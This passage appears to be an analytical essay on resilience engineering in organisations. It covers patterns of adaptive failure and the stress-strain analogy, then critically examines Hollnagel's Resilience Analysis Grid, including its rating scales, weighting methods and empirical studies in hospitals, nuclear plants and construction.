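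Cabon and colleagues are right that hours on duty are a poor measure of tiredness, but crews are not necessarily less tired when their employer measures fatigue directly. An inspector can check a limit on hours by reading a schedule, whereas checking a fatigue management system means judging how an airline collects its data and whether it acts on what it finds. The European combination of limits and monitoring therefore seems sensible, because monitoring can detect fatigue that occurs within the limits, and the limits still restrain an airline that would rather ignore it.

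Elizabeth Lay's case study of power-plant maintenance, in the same part of the guidebook, is about how people notice that something has become critical and deal with it. Maintenance is probably closer to most managers' situation than airline fatigue is, because it has no single number, like hours on duty, that can stand in for the risk.

### Three ways in which adaptation fails

A manager who wants to anticipate trouble has to decide how much capacity to leave unused. Pariès argues that no system can both fit present conditions perfectly and cope when they change. Spare crews, beds and time look wasteful until somebody needs them. Woods and Branlat help with this decision in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, which describes three patterns of failure that managers should learn to recognise early enough to escape, with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management.

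In decompensation, a system uses up its capacity to adapt while the disturbances keep growing. Suppose a fire commander has sent every available crew into a burning warehouse. The fire stops spreading, so the operation looks successful, but nobody is left to send when the building next door catches fire. The warning sign is a shrinking reserve while results still look good. The remedy is to call for more crews before committing the last ones, because new crews take time to arrive. Some crews will then be called unnecessarily, and a manager who criticises commanders for this will teach them to wait too long.

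People work at cross-purposes when each group does what makes sense for itself and the whole operation suffers. A crew that breaks windows to clear smoke may feed air to a fire that another crew is fighting inside. The hospital units that pushed patients back and forth are a documented example. Stephens and colleagues describe staff reserving beds they do not yet need as another early sign. They also point to arrangements that give one unit control over a decision and another unit responsibility for its results. They suggest agreeing in advance to share resources and having someone above the units watch how spare capacity is distributed. They admit that units might then manipulate what they report.

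In *Risks Out-of-Control*, the slides for a December 2025 talk, Woods (2025) applies related ideas to software. He asks how to design AI and other software agents that can work with people and with one another when something disrupts their work, and recommends that they adapt before they reach the limit of their capacity. He also presents Rayo and colleagues' re-analysis of eighteen aviation incidents and accidents. In some of these, one automated system compensated for another's misbehaviour and took the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew found it even harder to recover. This resembles decompensation, but the events involved aircraft automation, so they offer only indirect evidence about newer AI agents.

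The remaining pattern is getting stuck in outdated behaviour by relying too much on what worked before. A fire commander might keep crews inside a building even though the fire is weakening the roof, because attacking from inside has put out every similar fire. The warning sign is that people keep finding reasons to dismiss reports from the scene that no longer match what the plan predicted. Paries and Somvang use the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana to show how disastrous it can be to misread what is happening.

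They also describe exercises that can help a group question its first explanation. In "Crystal Ball", the group must assume that its explanation is wrong and find another that fits the same facts. In "Ritualised Dissent", somebody presents a plan and colleagues must attack it. A manager can use both exercises in planning and training. During an emergency, the anaesthetists' habit of calling a colleague may serve the same purpose, because the colleague is less committed to the original plan.

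All three patterns are easy to recognise in an accident report, where the reader knows the outcome, but much harder to recognise during a fire. For a while, a commander who persists with a failing plan looks the same as one whose plan is about to work.

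## Assessing how resilient an organisation is

A manager who has paid for training and spare staff will want to know, preferably before the next emergency, whether the organisation has become more resilient. In the guidebook's *Epilogue*, Hollnagel rejects the number of accidents as a measure because he sees resilience as something an organisation does.

A further, practical reason is that serious accidents are rare. At the national rate, the Beatson could expect to harm a patient seriously about once every five years. If such cases occur independently, the chance of a year without one is about 82%. If the department became twice as dangerous, the chance would still be 67%, so its manager can conclude very little from a year without serious harm.

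### Do more successes mean fewer failures?

Hollnagel (2010), in *How Resilient Is Your Organisation?*, proposed looking at what goes right as well as what goes wrong. He also made the stronger claim that "if an organisation is resilient, then it is also safe." He reasoned that nothing can succeed and fail at the same time, so when more things go right, fewer must go wrong.

This is true only if the total number of outcomes stays the same. A hospital that performs 10,000 operations with a 99% success rate has 100 failures. If it expands to 20,000 operations and raises its success rate to 99.2%, each patient is a little safer and there are 9,940 more successes, but failures rise to 160, so the hospital harms more people.

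Hollnagel could reply that he meant the rate. The claim is then true by definition, because the failure rate is one minus the success rate, and it gives no reason to think that adaptable organisations have a better rate. It also counts all failures equally, although one explosion can do more harm than a thousand late deliveries. Some events also go right and wrong at the same time, as when a train arrives on time because its driver passed a red signal.

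In slides from the same year, Hollnagel says resilience management aims to increase the number of things that go right, while safety management aims to reduce the number that go wrong. A growing organisation can meet the resilience goal and miss the safety goal, so its managers need to track both. Hollnagel is still right that successes vastly outnumber failures, so people who study only failures ignore most of the evidence.

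### Plotting how far an organisation stretches

In the 2008 volume, Woods and John Wreathall borrowed a graph from materials engineering that plots the load on a metal bar (stress) against how far the bar stretches (strain). In their version, the vertical axis shows the demand on an organisation, and the horizontal axis shows how far the organisation stretches to meet it. John Allspaw, a web engineer, quotes their chapter at length in *Fundamental*, a post on his blog, Kitchen Soap.

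Suppose an ambulance control room has enough dispatchers on its roster to handle 40 calls an hour. Up to that limit, the supervisor brings in one more dispatcher for every ten additional calls an hour. Woods and Wreathall call this range the uniform region, because the organisation's plans, training and staff stretch evenly with demand.

At 45 calls an hour, the rostered staff can no longer keep up and gaps appear in the service. The supervisor starts answering calls, somebody telephones colleagues at home, and dispatchers ask callers with minor injuries to ring back later. This is the extra region, where people keep the service going with extra work, extra resources and new strategies. If calls keep rising after people have exhausted these measures, the control room reaches its failure point and emergency calls go unanswered.

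The boundaries between these regions matter most to a manager. Staff have to notice that they have left the uniform region, and then judge how quickly they are approaching failure. Woods and Wreathall treat rapid collapse as one kind of brittleness. In a more resilient control room, people see early that their capacity is running out. They add capacity or reorganise the work, perhaps by arranging for a neighbouring control room to take the overflow. The organisation then has a new uniform region with a higher limit.

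Woods and Wreathall add that managers may misjudge where they are on the curve. They also warn that success can lead to heavier demands. If the control room copes with 60 calls an hour during a storm, its funders may come to expect the same every Saturday night.

The graph is a useful way to think about an organisation, but it is hard to draw for a real one. Engineers can break fifty bars in a laboratory to find out where they fail, but nobody can overload a real control room until callers die. The horizontal axis is also vague, because an organisation may stretch by spending money, making people wait or exhausting its staff, and these have no common unit. Allspaw applies the idea to web servers, which engineers can test with artificial traffic. He also describes how the people who run the servers compensate for weak software, and how this effort stays largely invisible until they burn out.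 Woods and Wreathall acknowledged that the analogy has limits.

The word "resilience" is also a problem, because materials engineers use it for the energy a bar can absorb and still spring back, which belongs to the uniform region. *Is toughness a better metaphor than resilience?* argues that toughness describes such systems better, because a material absorbs far more energy once it has begun to deform permanently. Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, also chose a new term, graceful extensibility, which he defines as a system's ability to extend its capacity to adapt when surprises challenge its boundaries. The control room's staff do roughly this in the extra region.

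The 2009 volume returned to the subject in a part called "Models and Measures", where Wreathall wrote about measuring resilience and Woods, Schenk and Allen compared several models of it. According to its abstract, *Resilience Engineering Perspectives, Volume 2* aims to find ways to measure resilience and to model systems to detect both desirable and undesirable results. Measuring depends on modelling because, as Hollnagel puts it in his slides, the model determines what to look for and how. Woods, Schenk and Allen called their comparison "initial", so the field had apparently not agreed on a model to base measurements on.

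### The Resilience Analysis Grid step by step

Hollnagel's Resilience Analysis Grid avoids the problem of plotting a curve by having people answer questions about the four abilities. Its users first decide what to assess. For the ambulance service, this might be the control room alone or the whole service, including its vehicles and crews.

They then adapt the questions. Hollnagel says in the chapter *RAG* of his later book *Safety-II in Practice* that he did not intend them to be used unchanged. For example, a general question about responding is "How fast can a response be given and how long can it be sustained?" The control room might instead ask how soon it can staff every desk at three in the morning, and for how many hours. On monitoring, Hollnagel asks "How is the validity of the indicators established?" On anticipating, he asks how many years ahead the organisation looks, and on learning,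 "Does the organisation consider both failures and successes?" The detailed version has ten items on responding alone, including what triggers a response and when people should return to normal.

Hollnagel thinks that answering the questions in a detailed assessment takes some expertise in safety management and resilience engineering, but that knowing how the organisation works matters more. This is a reason to include dispatchers, since a panel of managers may rate work as imagined rather than as it is done.

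Respondents rate each item on six levels, and Hollnagel tells them to judge how the organisation typically works, not its recent accidents. The rating is "excellent" if the organisation exceeds the criteria, "satisfactory" if it fully meets all reasonable criteria, and "acceptable" if it meets the nominal ones. It is "unacceptable" if the organisation does not meet the nominal criteria, "deficient" if it lacks sufficient capability to meet them, and "missing" if it has no capability at all. The labels could easily confuse people, because many would take "unacceptable" to be worse than "deficient".

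The users then plot the ratings on a radar chart, which has one spoke for each ability or item and a line joining the scores. They discuss the result, choose what to improve, weigh the costs and benefits, and decide when to expect an effect. Hollnagel wants them to repeat the assessment regularly, because each assessment describes the organisation only at that time.

Here is an invented example. The ambulance service scores its abilities from 0 (missing) to 5 (excellent), and does so again two years later.

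| | Responding | Monitoring | Anticipating | Learning | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assessment | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Two years later | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first profile shows that the service needs to start planning ahead, for instance by estimating how many calls a new housing estate will generate. By the second assessment it has done this, but its responding and monitoring have got worse, perhaps because it moved experienced dispatchers into the planning team. It now needs to find out why, and probably to move some of them back. A manager who looked only at the mean would see no change.

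The mean is also doubtful because the ratings are ranks. "Satisfactory" is better than "acceptable", but nobody has established by how much. Other scores that keep the levels in the same order would change the result. If the service had scored "satisfactory" as 4.5 instead of 4, the first mean would be 3.25 and the service would seem to have got worse. If it had kept "satisfactory" at 4 but scored "deficient" as 0.5 instead of 1, the first mean would be 2.875 and the service would seem to have improved. Averaging also conflicts with Hollnagel's own rule that a system lacking any one ability is not resilient, even if it excels at others.

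### Questions people could not or would not answer

Adapting the questions has proved difficult. In *Using the Resilience Assessment Grid to Analyse and Improve Organisational Resilience*, Alders, Rafferty and Anderson (2022) describe the original questions as high-level and abstract, with little guidance on how to fit them to a workplace.

For a master's thesis at Hasselt University in Belgium, *The Resilience Analysis Grid in Healthcare*, Dirkx (2025) put Hollnagel's 39 original questions, without adapting them, into an online survey of health care workers. He asked whether they could answer each question and whether it seemed relevant, rather than asking them to rate their organisations. Eighteen people responded to at least one question and eleven finished. Seven others contacted the researchers to say they had not completed the survey because the questions were too difficult to understand.

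Those who responded were fairly positive, but for five of the ten monitoring questions, fewer than half said they could answer. All eleven who reached the question about learning from successes as well as failures thought it relevant. The sample is very small and leaves out the people who struggled most, so the true picture is probably worse. But Dirkx tested the questions in a way Hollnagel advises against, and his result supports that advice.

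Sakuda and Kitamura (2019), in *Resilience Assessment Grid (RAG) for Facilitating Safety Consciousness of Nuclear Power Plant*, met reluctance at a Japanese nuclear power company. They began with two researchers who had long experience as plant operators. Even after the Fukushima accident, both insisted that their procedures covered every class of accident, including those that damage the reactor core, and saw no need to prepare for the unexpected.

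Sakuda and Kitamura changed the questions three times in three years. They first limited them to events that could lead to a severe accident, and made some of them multiple choice. Then they had operators answer mainly the questions about responding and monitoring, while the safety division answered those about learning and anticipating. Finally, they asked staff to name a situation in which they would have serious difficulty doing an assigned task, and to say what caused the difficulty and why nobody had removed the cause.

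Engineers at the Takahama plant received this last version well, and Sakuda and Kitamura report that it made people more aware of the plant's weak points. Sakuda and Kitamura give no scores and had not yet used the grid across the whole plant. The version that worked produces a list of problems instead of a rating, and a plant manager may well find the list more useful.

### Hospital scores and how to weight them

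Hospitals have used the grid more than most workplaces. *The application of resilience assessment grid in healthcare* (Safi, Thude and colleagues, 2022) found twelve studies, mostly in emergency and anaesthesia departments. These studies used rating scales of four to seven points and calculated scores in different ways. Hollnagel co-wrote *Measurement of resilience potential* (2020), which adapted the grid for emergency departments in Taiwan and tried it on a group of four staff.

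Several of the questionnaires were unbalanced. One, for nurses in a British acute medical unit, had 23 questions about responding and only three about anticipating. A researcher who averages all the answers in that survey unintentionally gives responding almost eight times as much weight as anticipating.

Hollnagel accepts that the abilities differ in importance. A fire brigade needs to respond more than it needs to anticipate, while a sales organisation may need both equally. Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, a research group in Rome, therefore tried to weight the abilities. They explain on their *RAG* web page that they use the analytic hierarchy process, in which people compare two items at a time and say which matters more and by how much, and the weights are calculated from these judgements. The group tried the method with twelve anaesthetists in an Italian hospital and then surveyed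 172 respondents in sixteen countries.

Weighting shows how important each ability is judged to be, but a weighted average can still hide a serious weakness. Suppose the ambulance service gives responding a weight of 40%, monitoring 30%, learning 20% and anticipating 10%. Its first profile then scores 3.5 and its second 3, so the profile with almost no ability to anticipate looks better. Safi and colleagues also consider the method so time-consuming that it may put managers off. They warn against adding up items unless a statistical analysis shows that the items are related.

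Afonso-Fernandes, Barbosa and colleagues studied the safety of hospital staff, not patients, in *Assessing resilience potentials in management of occupational safety and health in hospitals* (published online in August 2025 and in the journal's 2026 volume). After consulting nineteen experts, they gave 47 questions to 404 employees of three Portuguese public hospitals. They analysed the answers using factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. After they dropped eighteen questions that fitted badly, the remaining 29 fell into four groups matching Hollnagel's four abilities.

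This is the best statistical support the grid has, though the researchers confirmed the grouping on the same answers they had used to find it. It shows that staff who rate one aspect of learning highly tend to rate other aspects highly too, which does not establish that their hospital learns. The most useful result for a manager may be that, in each hospital, the lowest-rated item on responding was whether staff had the resources to work safely under pressure.

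*Quantifying resilience potentials in construction* (Tierra-Arévalo, Pardo-Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial on a building site in Málaga with an average workforce of 65. The thirteen participants, all managers or safety specialists, rated the site's safety plan on a scale from 0 to 5, giving it 3.09 for responding, 1.99 for monitoring, 2.12 for learning and 1.80 for anticipating. The researchers combined these into an overall score of 2.25, which obscures how much higher the score for responding was. One of the lowest ratings for responding, 1.92, was for letting workers adjust their own actions, and it would have been worth asking the workers whether they did so anyway.

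### Are the ratings too subjective?

All these scores are opinions, so two dispatchers may disagree about whether their service is "acceptable", and a manager whose bonus depends on the score may rate the service too highly. Hollnagel replies that the grid is for managing one organisation over time. According to Safi and colleagues, he does not consider it suitable for comparing organisations. Even if the level of the ratings is not informative, changes in them still are, provided the same people are equally strict each year.

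The Portuguese results show why he is right to be wary of comparisons. Staff at one hospital rated learning at 3.5 and staff at another at 2.9. But 64% of respondents at the higher-scoring hospital had worked there for more than fifteen years, against about 20% at the other. The gap may be due more to who answered than to how well either hospital learns. In *Resilience Analysis Grid–Rasch Rating Scale Model for Measuring Organizational Resilience Potential*, Falegnami, Tomassi and colleagues (2025) nevertheless want to use the grid for studies across organisations. They add a Rasch model, a statistical method that estimates respondents' levels and the difficulty of the questions on a common scale. This could help with the problem of averaging ranks, but it cannot show whether a confident answer is correct.

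Hollnagel's reply is weaker when an organisation is getting worse slowly. People used to short staffing may keep rating it as acceptable, so their scores stay level while the service deteriorates. Resilience engineers set out to detect this kind of drift. Scores can also change because of staff turnover, or because training teaches people to notice faults they used to overlook.

Some of the questions have factual answers, which would help. In his slides, Hollnagel (2017) asks how many resources an organisation allocates to being ready and how long it takes to interpret a measurement after making it. An ambulance service could record the number of dispatchers on call and the date of its last drill beside each rating. If the rating stayed at 4 while the number on call fell from six to two, somebody would have to explain why.

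### Whether the scores predict performance

Nobody seems to have shown that an organisation with high scores copes better when trouble comes. All twelve studies in Safi and colleagues' review reported that the grid helped people understand everyday work, and all identified areas for improvement. Only two reported that anyone had made the improvements, and none measured the benefits systematically. Dirkx calls for research linking scores to patient safety, and the Portuguese researchers did not compare their scores with injuries to staff. Tierra-Arévalo and colleagues' overview of earlier work mentions one health care study that correlated the four abilities with measures of quality, but such a correlation does not show that scores can predict how an organisation will perform.

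Hollnagel advises against comparing organisations, so scoring twenty emergency departments and seeing which ones cope with a bad winter is ruled out, or at least would give a result that is hard to interpret. A test could instead follow one organisation for years and check whether its scores fall before its performance does, as a leading indicator should. This requires repeated assessments, and only one of the twelve health care studies made them. In that study, an emergency department in Canada developed 23 questions with 35 of its staff, discussed them at monthly meetings, and tied an action plan to measures of its own performance.
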